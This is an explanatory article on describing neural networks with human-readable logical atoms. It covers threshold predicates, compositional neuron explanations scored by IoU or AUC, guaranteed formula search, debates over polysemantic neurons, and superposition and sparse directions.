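# Explaining neural networks by human-readable logical atoms

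## What does it mean to explain a network by logical atoms?

A neural network computes its output from an input through many intermediate numbers. Training, rather than a person, adjusts the formulas for these numbers, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. The resulting network can work very well and still be almost unreadable. One line of research tries to restate what such a network has learned in logic. Researchers look for small yes-or-no statements about an input, called atoms, such as "there is a beak", and connect each one to something they can measure inside the network. They then join the atoms with AND, OR and NOT into rules such as "beak AND claw implies bird".

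*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) notes that the 1943 paper that founded the study of artificial neural networks already treated them as a kind of logical system. Researchers have extracted rules from trained networks since the 1990s. Logic appeals to them because it is compositional, meaning that a reader who understands the parts and how they are joined understands the whole. Anyone who knows what a beak and a claw are, and what AND means, can understand the bird rule, but would still have to check whether it is true of the network.

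### From a number to a predicate

A small image classifier might have one task, sorting photos into "bird" and "not bird". Each photo enters as a list of pixel brightnesses and passes through several layers of neurons. In this literature, a neuron is one number that the network computes. The network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The neuron's value for a given photo is called its activation on that photo.

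Suppose the last layer before the output has four neurons, and a photo of a pigeon produces the activations (0.2, 2.3, 0, 1.7). This list, a vector, is the photo's representation at that layer, and the output depends on the photo only through it. Suppose the network then adds the second and fourth activations, subtracts 3, and outputs "bird" if the result is zero or more. For this photo, the result is 2.3 + 1.7 − 3 = 1, so the output is "bird".

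A threshold converts a neuron's graded activation into a logical statement that is either true or false. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a method for extracting rules from trained networks, defines a predicate p(x), which is a true-or-false function of the input x. It equals 1 (true) when the neuron's activation on x is at least the threshold t, and 0 (false) otherwise. If t = 1.5 for the second neuron, the predicate is true for the pigeon, because the neuron's activation is 2.3.

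For each neuron, Geng and colleagues search for the threshold t with the highest purity, which is the share of inputs in the class that reach t plus the share of all other inputs that stay below it. If 90% of bird photos reach 1.5 and 80% of the other photos do not, the purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A threshold that separates the classes perfectly scores 2, while a useless one that every photo reaches scores 1. Even the best threshold discards information, since a threshold of 1.5 treats activations of 1.6 and 9 the same.

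The purity criterion yields a predicate that is true mostly of birds. The procedure does not use the concept of a beak, so the claim that the second neuron stands for beaks needs separate evidence. For now, we assume that this claim is right and that the fourth neuron likewise stands for claws.

### Atomic formulas and rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an atomic formula as a predicate letter together with the terms it applies to, where a term is a name or a variable. For example, Beak(x) is an atomic formula, and it contains no smaller formula. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") build larger formulas out of atomic ones. In the work on networks, a rule is a formula whose "if" part joins atoms and whose "then" part is an output of the network or the activity of another part of it.

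Propositional logic takes whole statements as its units. One letter stands for "there is a beak in this photo", another for "there is a claw in this photo", and the logic ignores what goes on inside either statement. First-order logic opens the statements up. It has predicates with arguments, along with the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), so that the bird rule becomes

∀x (Beak(x) ∧ Claw(x) → Bird(x)).

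First-order logic can also express relations, for example that beak y and claw z belong to the same animal. Rules extracted from networks often make little use of this. Geng and colleagues describe their rules as first-order, but x stands for an entire input and every predicate has one argument, so each is in effect a propositional rule applied to one input at a time. A photo of a cat's paw with its claws out, next to a toucan's head, would satisfy the bird rule even though the beak and claws belong to different animals.

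An implication also runs in one direction only. In the small classifier the rule always holds, because two activations of at least 1.5 add up to at least 3. The converse is false. A duck on the water with its feet hidden might give 3.5 for the beak neuron and 0 for the claw neuron, and the output would still be "bird" because the sum is above 3. Using OR to add a second clause (a group of atoms joined by AND) gives the rule "beak and claw both at least 1.5, or beak at least 3", which covers the duck but misses a photo with activations of 2.9 and 0.5. More clauses cover more photos, but no finite number covers every case, because the network adds the two activations while a clause can only compare each one with a fixed threshold. A short rule for a network is therefore usually an approximation, even when its atoms are exactly right.

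Published rules look much like the invented one. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a rule for the mangrove cuckoo: buff belly AND grey legs AND NOT black back. The rule uses the stronger connective "if and only if", so it is meant to cover every mangrove cuckoo as well as exclude everything else. Authors use the terms slightly differently. In *LogicCBMs* (2025), a "predicate" is a compound such as orange AND vegetable AND healthy, which most others would call a clause made of three predicates.

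### Two senses of "atom"

The word "atom" has a second meaning in this field, which comes from signal processing. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) writes a signal, such as a stretch of sound, as a weighted sum of elementary waveforms. Each available waveform is called an atom and the full set is called the dictionary, a usage the paper credits to Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang. *Sparse Representations* (Mallat, 2009) compares this to ordinary language, where a richer dictionary allows shorter and more precise sentences. Similarly, a larger dictionary of waveforms allows a signal to be written with fewer of them.

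Put a network's representation in place of the sound and the same mathematics applies. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the representation f(x) of an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

Each a is a direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons of the layer, and each z measures how strongly its concept is present in x. The pigeon might be represented as 2.1 times a beak direction plus 0.8 times a claw direction, with every other z at zero. The beak had its own neuron in the small classifier, but it doesn't need one here. The dictionary may hold many more directions than the layer has neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers try to separate these directions with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

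Peng and colleagues illustrate why these directions are called atomic by imagining someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and needs something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree" to describe it. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. Their theory is that a dictionary tends towards such separate units when it must stay small and describe each input with few words.

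However, a direction is a vector, so it is neither true nor false. Vectors combine by addition, which has no direct counterpart to NOT or OR. A threshold connects the two senses. "The beak coefficient of x is at least t" is an atomic formula about x, and the direction makes it measurable. Peng and colleagues apply a similar threshold to test whether a learned dictionary has recovered a feature. They compare the inputs on which the true coefficient exceeds zero with those on which the learned coefficient exceeds some threshold.

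An atom that is smallest in one sense may not be smallest in the other. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionary atoms with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts break word meanings into elementary units. A few atoms each matched a whole unit, but more often one unit corresponded to several atoms from different layers. "Beak" could easily be a single atom in a rule but a combination of several atoms in the dictionary.

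### What counts as a concept

Checking whether a neuron stands for beaks requires a definition of the concept "beak". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a concept with its extension, the set of inputs that have it, so "beak" is the set of photos that show a beak. We can then check how well this set matches the set of photos on which the neuron is active.

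Zhang and colleagues stress that the match between a concept and a neuron can look different depending on which one starts from. Someone looking for the concept "tiger" may find a neuron that is active on every tiger, then examine that neuron and find that its set also contains all the cars. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. On the set view, this is partly a fact about human vocabulary, since tigers and cars together form a valid set, but no language has needed a word for it.

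Many philosophers would object that a concept is more than its extension. On one rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) traces to Gottlob Frege, a concept is a sense, or a way of presenting things. Two concepts can then differ even if they apply to exactly the same things, just as the names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" differ in sense but refer to the same man. Other philosophers take concepts to be mental representations, or abilities such as telling cats from non-cats.

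The set view is popular here because one can measure sets. Its drawback is that if every photo in a collection that shows a beak also shows feathers, and vice versa, then "beak" and "feathers" are the same concept for that collection. Distinguishing them requires photos that show only one of the two.

### Finding, naming and combining

The work has three parts: finding the atoms by choosing neurons or directions and thresholds, naming them so that "second neuron at least 1.5" becomes "beak", and combining them into rules. The order can vary. Geng and colleagues build rules from unnamed predicates first and name the predicates afterwards. For text, they name a predicate by masking a keyword in the input and checking whether the predicate flips from true to false. The equivalent for the pigeon would be to paint over its beak and check whether the second neuron drops below 1.5.

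In the post-hoc approach, researchers do all three jobs after training, on a network that nobody designed to be readable. They can also do some of the jobs during training. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the concept bottleneck model, in which one layer has a neuron for each concept and the output depends on that layer alone. Finding and naming the concepts then happen during training, but people must first label the beaks and claws in the training set as well as the birds. The rules may still come later, from comparing the concept neurons with the outputs.

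A network can also combine concepts internally. *LogicCBMs* adds a module of logic gates after the concept neurons, and training selects which concepts to pair and which gates to apply. d'Avila Garcez and Odense distinguish two older approaches. In a strong encoding, engineers set the weights so that the network provably implements a given set of rules, although further training on data can erase them. In a soft encoding, training penalizes each rule violation, so the data can override a wrong rule.

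### Three standards for an explanation

An explanation of this kind can succeed or fail in three separate ways.

It can predict the network's outputs. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. This is different from accuracy, the share on which the rules give the correct answer. On a benchmark called MAGIC, the rules of Geng and colleagues agreed with the network on 90.8% of inputs and with the true labels on 84.6%. (Hu and colleagues use "fidelity" for something else again, how closely a weighted sum of atoms reconstructs the representation.)

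An explanation by logical atoms can name the parts that the network computes with. Neither matching the network's outputs nor finding information about beaks in a representation shows that it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) notes that a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, can detect that information is present without explaining how, or whether, the network uses it.

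An atom can also match the real-world concept it names, so that "beak" is true of photos with beaks and false of the rest. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes three metrics for such comparisons on CUB, a collection of bird photos, because the field had no systematic check that the concepts a method ranks as important align with what people understand by them.

Suppose instead that the small classifier was trained on photos of birds in flight and other animals on grass, and learned to detect sky. The third neuron is active when the upper half of the photo is pale and even, and the output depends on that neuron alone. The second and fourth neurons are also active on most photos with sky, but their weights in the final step are zero. A researcher looks at the photos that activate the second neuron most, sees a beak in each, and names the neuron "beak". The researcher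 names the fourth neuron "claw" in the same way. The rule "if beak AND claw, then bird; otherwise, not bird" agrees with the network on 970 of 1,000 photos similar to the training photos.

The rule's fidelity is 97%, but it is wrong about which activations the network uses and what they detect. Setting the second and fourth activations to zero does not change the output, so the network does not use them to compute it. The "beak" neuron stays inactive when the network is shown a photo of a parrot in a kitchen, although the beak is in full view. This photo does not lower the fidelity, because the network and the rule both output "not bird".

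Suppose the researcher instead trains a probe on photos in which people have marked the beaks, and the probe finds beaks reliably, even in kitchens. A rule that uses this atom and a claw atom made the same way matches the world and still predicts the network's outputs well on photos of birds in flight. It fails the second standard as badly as before. Fidelity always depends on the set of inputs, and this rule loses it on photos of parrots indoors.

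The rule "sky implies bird", with its atom fixed to the third neuron, could meet all three standards even though the classifier it describes is bad, because the standards apply only to the explanation. A faithful account of a bad classifier is arguably the most useful explanation possible here.

Building logical rules into a network does not by itself stop it from using the sky to recognize birds. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn of reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies its rules under an interpretation that nobody intended. Suppose engineers train a classifier to obey "beak AND claw implies bird", but label each photo only "bird" or "not bird". Training can turn both the "beak" neuron and the "claw" neuron into sky detectors. The network then follows the rule on every photo, and its output does come from those two neurons, but neither neuron detects beaks or claws.

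## How is a single neuron described by a logical formula?

Naming a neuron "beak" after looking at the photos that activate it most doesn't measure how well the name fits. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, a method that replaces this inspection with a count. It uses a probing dataset, a collection of inputs that people have labeled with the concepts each one contains. For photos, the labels are masks, which record whether each pixel belongs to a beak, to water and so on. The method also turns the neuron's activations into a mask and picks the concept whose mask overlaps with it best.

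A single concept often describes a neuron poorly, because a neuron may respond to both dog faces and car windows, or to water only when it is not blue. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore allows the description to be a logical formula that combines concepts. Later researchers have mostly kept this approach and changed the search, the score or the list of concepts.

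### From activations to an overlap score

The researcher first runs the network on the probing dataset and records the neuron's activations. The image networks in these studies are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at many positions in a photo, so one neuron produces a coarse grid of activations for each photo. Mu and Andreas stretched this grid to the size of the photo so that every pixel had a value.

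Each neuron then gets its own threshold, commonly the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all pixels in the dataset. The neuron counts as active at those pixels and inactive everywhere else. This threshold does not depend on class, whereas Geng and colleagues chose theirs to separate one class from the rest.

The last step is to compare the neuron's mask with the mask of each concept. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of places where both are present divided by the number where at least one is. It is 1 if the two masks coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Six places are enough for an invented example:

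| Place | Neuron | Water | River | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | yes | no | no |
| 2 | active | yes | no | no |
| 3 | active | no | yes | no |
| 4 | active | no | no | no |
| 5 | inactive | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | inactive | no | yes | yes |

Water and the neuron overlap at places 1 and 2 and together cover places 1 to 5, so the IoU is 2/5 = 0.40. River scores 1/5 = 0.20 and blue scores 0. Network Dissection would stop here and label the neuron "water".

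The formula "water OR river" also covers place 3, but it adds place 6, where the neuron is inactive. Its IoU is 3/6 = 0.50. Adding "AND NOT blue" removes places 5 and 6, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers places 1, 2 and 3, and its IoU is 3/4 = 0.75. Place 4 remains unexplained because none of the three concepts is present there. Mu and Andreas found this formula for a real neuron, number 483 in the network they studied.

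### Searching for the formula

A person can try every formula when there are only three concepts to combine, but a thousand concepts give too many formulas to try. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Their program extends each kept formula by one concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, then scores all the results and keeps the best ten. It stops when the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts.

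Beam search can miss the best formula. Suppose the program keeps only one formula at a time in the example above. It starts from "water", which scores 0.40. The extensions "water OR river" and "water AND NOT blue" tie at 0.50. If the program keeps the second, the best formula it can still reach is "(water AND NOT blue) OR river", which scores only 3/5 = 0.60 because adding the river last brings back the blue stretch at place 6. A wider beam makes such misses rarer but does not rule them out.

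### What the formulas revealed

Mu and Andreas applied the procedure to the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained to recognize scenes such as corridors. Their probing photos were labeled with 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colors. Each neuron's best single concept had an IoU of 0.059 on average. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average to 0.099, and longer ones added little.

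Some rise in IoU was expected, because a longer formula can fit the data more closely. But the longer formulas also corrected plainly misleading labels. The best single concept for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17 by including pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, while excluding football fields. Longer formulas also distinguished better between neurons. Fifteen neurons shared the label "pool table" when each was described by one concept, but with three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique to one neuron.

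The two researchers then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by eye and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as words about bathrooms. Another 10 had learned a narrower version of a listed concept, like the neuron for water that is not blue. The other 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated until you looked at the pictures. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. The remaining 40 neurons (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some concepts that seemed unrelated.

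### When a good fit is a bad sign

Mu and Andreas tested whether a network is more accurate where its neurons are easier to describe. For each neuron, they measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In the scene classifier, accuracy rose with IoU, with a correlation of 0.31 across neurons.

They repeated the test on a network trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence pairs replaced pixels as the inputs. The concepts were the presence of particular words or parts of speech in either sentence, and the share of words the two sentences had in common. The correlation was −0.60, so the network did worse on the inputs that activated its best-described neurons.

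The reversal comes from the vocabulary. People had labelled the scene photos with things that matter for recognizing a scene, so a neuron that matches "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" is probably useful for recognizing bathrooms. Inference depends on how the meanings of two sentences relate, which no short formula about which words occur can capture. If such a formula describes a neuron well, the neuron has probably picked up a shortcut. One such neuron was active when the hypothesis contained "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and it pushed the network towards "contradiction", because many of the contradictory hypotheses in the training data contained such words. IoU alone is no sign of quality, since its relation to accuracy depends on the concepts the researcher listed.

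Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to fool the networks with what they called "copy-paste" examples. They picked a neuron with a large weight towards some class and a formula that looked like a mistake, then edited an input by hand to satisfy or violate the formula. For example, the neuron for water that is not blue contributed to the class "swimming hole". When they turned the water blue in a photo classified as "swimming hole", the network's prediction changed to "grotto". The same happened with several other networks trained on the same photos, which suggests that the bias came from the training data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made the ResNet-18 predict "clean room", but did not fool the other networks.

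The same approach worked on sentences. A premise about three women preparing a meal entails the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts. The network labeled the pair a contradiction, as they had expected from the formula for one of its neurons ("nobody" in the hypothesis).

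These tests are stronger evidence than overlap, because a wrong formula probably wouldn't predict how an edit changes the output. But the cases are hand-picked, and an edit to the input changes many neurons at once. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

### Finding the best formula with certainty

For several years nobody knew how often beam search missed the best formula, because checking every formula was infeasible. The largest setting in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) has 1,198 concepts and three connectives, which gives 3² × 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196, or about 15 billion, formulas with exactly three concepts. Scoring each one means comparing masks over the whole probing dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to discard most formulas without scoring them.

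They start by dividing the labelled places into two kinds, those that carry exactly one concept and those that carry several. In the example, places 1, 2 and 3 carry one concept each, while 5 and 6 carry two. The IoU of a formula then becomes

IoU = (hits at single-concept places + hits at shared places) / (active places + extras at single-concept places + extras at shared places).

A hit is a place the formula covers where the neuron is active, and an extra is a place it covers where the neuron is inactive. For "water", the score is (2 + 0)/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.40, the same as before, but its parts are easier to predict.

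At single-concept places, the counts give the exact effect of adding a new concept. OR adds the two counts, AND gives zero, and AND NOT leaves the current formula's count unchanged. At shared places, the counts give only a range. Suppose the neuron is active at 60 shared places, of which the current formula covers 40 and the new concept covers 30. Joined by OR, they cover between 40 and 60 places. Joined by AND, they cover at least 10, because 40 and 30 add up to 10 more than 60, and at most 30.

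From these ranges, the program computes a lower and an upper bound on each formula's IoU. The upper bound also allows for the concepts that could raise the IoU most if added before the formula reaches the maximum length. If a formula's upper bound is below another formula's lower bound, the program drops it and every longer formula that could be built from it. It works through the remaining formulas in order, starting with the highest upper bound. Because the upper bound is never too low, the program never drops the best formula. This guarantee holds only for the given concepts, threshold and maximum length, and only among formulas that are built by adding one concept at a time and use no concept twice.

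With 1,198 often overlapping concepts, the guaranteed search took about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than ordinary beam search. A beam search that used the new estimates took two minutes but had no guarantee.

La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the optimal formulas with those from beam search. Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161, all image classifiers. Even where it picked the wrong concepts, its score was usually close to the best. Among the ResNet-18 neurons where the two searches disagreed, the optimal formulas raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077. In the DenseNet-161, they raised it from 0.039 to 0.041, close to the 0.04 threshold below which researchers commonly regard a neuron as uninterpretable.

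Some of the differences change a formula's meaning more than its score. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Only the first formula implies that the neuron would be inactive on a ball pit in a dining room. The dataset contains no such photo, so the two formulas have the same IoU, and even a perfect search can't determine which is right about that case.

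### Other scores and other vocabularies

A better search still relies on a threshold, masks and a list of concepts. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that does not use the first two. It needs only labels for whole images and scores a formula by AUC, the probability that a random image that satisfies the formula activates the neuron more strongly than a random image that does not. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. INVERT also includes a test of statistical significance.

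Unlike IoU, AUC can be high for a label that covers only a small part of what a neuron responds to. If 100 of 10,000 photos show trucks, 10 of those show garbage trucks, and a neuron responds to all trucks alike, the label "truck" gets an AUC of 1. The label "garbage truck" gets about 0.995, because a photo of a garbage truck ranks above every photo without a truck and, on average, half of the other truck photos. Its IoU would be only 0.1. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of the images that a formula must cover. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to 0.3% of the images. A formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars applied to 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82.

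A further test compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because training assigns a class to each. On three image classifiers, INVERT labeled 73% to 87% of the neurons correctly, against 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which depends on location, because these neurons give only one number per image. On two networks that label every pixel, the methods were nearly equal. Both scored 95% on one network, and on the other INVERT scored 99% and Network Dissection 95%.

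Neither score helps if the right concept is missing from the list. INVERT's best label for one neuron in an image classifier was "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the probing dataset, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This neuron was also one of the three that contributed most to the class "carton", so the network was using watermarks to recognize boxes, which could not be seen from the old label.

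One remedy is a much larger vocabulary. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues use concept induction, a technique from formal logic. It searches a background ontology for a description that fits a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. An ontology is a list of classes and their relations, for example that every river is a body of water. Theirs has about two million classes from Wikipedia. The procedure consists of logical steps that a person can check, unlike a neural network that produces labels. But people found labels from GPT-4, a language model given the same task, easier to understand, and they preferred labels written by humans to both.

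Dalal and colleagues also object that many methods check only whether a concept activates the neuron. A neuron that is active on every photo with sky may also be active on photos of rivers and skyscrapers, in which case its activity is weak evidence of sky. They attach an error margin to each label, which estimates how likely an input that activates the neuron is to fit the label.

A longer list of concept names does not provide masks, though, and drawing masks by hand is slow. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use a second network to draw masks for any concept a user types in. For the scene classifier, these masks did about as well as human ones, with an average IoU of 0.079 against 0.070 at the highest activations.

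The advantage was clearer for a network trained to tell bird species apart, for which no suitable human masks existed. With masks from an unrelated set of scene photos, the formulas contained concepts such as "pool table" and "car". In a study with 100 participants, these formulas scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the task, while the new method's formulas scored 4.30.

The drawback is that the label now also depends on the second network. At the highest activations, formulas from human masks and from machine-made masks shared only 56% of their labels. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player", but in others the second network had mislabeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. When La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that one neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, they added the missing concepts to the list and the IoU rose. A bad suggestion from a user does little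 harm because the search leaves out concepts that do not improve the overlap.

### What a low score leaves unexplained

Even the best formulas of ten concepts have an average IoU of only 0.099. If a formula covers a share p of the neuron's active places, and the neuron is active at a share q of the places the formula covers, then 1/IoU = 1/p + 1/q − 1. When p and q are equal, an IoU of 0.099 puts both at about 18%. Such a formula misses about four-fifths of the neuron's strongest activity, and the neuron is inactive at about four-fifths of the places the formula covers.

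Part of this gap comes from the measurement. The threshold makes every neuron active at 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels, its IoU cannot exceed 0.25, even if the neuron is never active outside it. The neuron's activation grid is also much coarser than the concept masks. Mu and Andreas mention further possible causes, including noisy activations and concepts missing from the dataset. A low IoU alone is not enough to distinguish these causes from a mere mismatch in size.

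Passing the usual cutoff of 0.04 doesn't mean much either, since "bullring" passed it with 0.05. Even a high score can be uninformative. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and explained each range separately. The lowest range had the highest average IoU, about 0.21, but its formulas were often defaults shared by many neurons, built from concepts such as "building" or "person" that cover a lot of every photo.

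### Several concepts or one without a name?

Mu and Andreas called a neuron polysemantic when they saw no connection between the concepts in its formula. That judgement depends on which labels are available and on who is judging. If there had been a label for vertical rails, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" would have been a single atom. The same could be true of some of the 40 neurons they called polysemantic.

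Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this is the normal case. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had earlier helped make polysemantic neurons well known. The most famous one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such neurons as a sign of superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts together for lack of room, but Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence.

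According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the right atom is "V shape", and "cat face OR car front" only lists where V shapes tend to occur. The two descriptions agree on most photos of cats and cars, but only "V shape" predicts that the neuron will respond to a V-shaped pattern on something else. The researcher's post had a mixed reception. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

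Like a shared shape, a neuron's history can make the combination of inputs it responds to seem less arbitrary. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself" as well. A formula for this neuron still needs an OR, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy" and the history does not supply a single atom that covers both.

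Neurons in language models such as Qwen3-32B can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and estimates, from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of these cases have one main function, often with smaller related ones, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

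*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested descriptions more directly. AI agents described neurons of a related model in ordinary language, and another model used the descriptions to judge which passages would activate each neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, but this test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with a given description. More impressively, the agents could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

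The formula also depends on whether it describes what activates a neuron or what the neuron does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that contributes to the output "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. If the neuron is described by its inputs, as in the procedure of Mu and Andreas, it needs a formula like "password cracking OR Gospels" and looks polysemantic, even though it contributes to the same output in both contexts. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

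Most of this newer evidence comes from language models, so we cannot infer from it how many of the 40 polysemantic neurons in the ResNet-18 have a hidden common pattern. Even with one clear description per neuron, a large model would not be easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold.

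## How are atoms found when no single neuron carries them?

The searches described so far fit a formula to one neuron at a time, which helps little when a neuron responds to a mixture of inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A long OR could describe this neuron but would not supply an atom for Korean text alone. Such an atom may still exist as a direction across many neurons. To look for directions, researchers need an assumption about how networks store concepts and a method that fits it. Today they usually use a sparse autoencoder.

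### Concepts as directions

The assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network's representation of an input x is a weighted sum of directions:

f(x) = Az(x).

This is the sum from the first section in shorter notation. The columns of the matrix A are the directions, and the list z(x) contains their strengths. Peng and colleagues use a version in which at most K strengths are above zero for each input, because a single photo or sentence involves only a few of all possible concepts.

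Without this limit, the representation f(x) could not determine the concepts, because when there are more directions than neurons, many different lists z give the same f(x). Two different lists with at most K non-zero entries each differ in at most 2K places. If A never turns such a difference into zero, no two of these sparse lists share a representation, so z(x) can in principle be worked out from f(x).

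In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) show representations adding in an image network. They gave the network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two representations was close to the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, but adding the pixels of two pictures gave no such match.

Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis extends. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate a strong version, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. They find good support only for the weak version. One proposed counterexample is the months of the year, whose representations lie in order around a circle. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can also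 arise when a network compresses concepts that have one direction each. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis cannot be tested until a researcher states the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

### Three concepts in two neurons

In superposition, a layer with two neurons can store three concepts, such as beak, wheel and flame. It can represent them as three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for beak, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheel and (−0.5, −0.87) for flame. The first neuron changes with all three concepts, and the second rises with wheels and falls with flames, so neither neuron represents a single concept.

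We read a concept off the representation by multiplying the representation by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. A photo with only a beak has the representation (1, 0). Its readings are 1 for beak and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. The two negative readings are interference, caused by directions that are not at right angles. A threshold at zero removes them.

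| Strengths (beak, wheel, flame) | Readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two concepts are equally strong, the threshold still picks out the right two, but each registers at half its strength. A weak wheel next to a strong beak is not detected. When all three concepts are present, their directions cancel, and the rest of the network receives the same input as it would for a photo with none of them. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

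*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce networks that store more features than they have neurons. Each small network had to compress a list of artificial features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two neurons, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. Networks without a final step that sets negative values to zero never stored more features than they had neurons.

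A more elaborate procedure than a reading and a threshold could recover the weak wheel, because no other pair of positive strengths gives the same representation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the number of neurons needed depends on how the concepts are decoded. If k concepts are active at once, this number grows roughly in proportion to k when any decoding procedure is allowed, but roughly with k² when each concept needs a simple linear reading. Adding a threshold to the readings changes little. With either kind of decoding, the total number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

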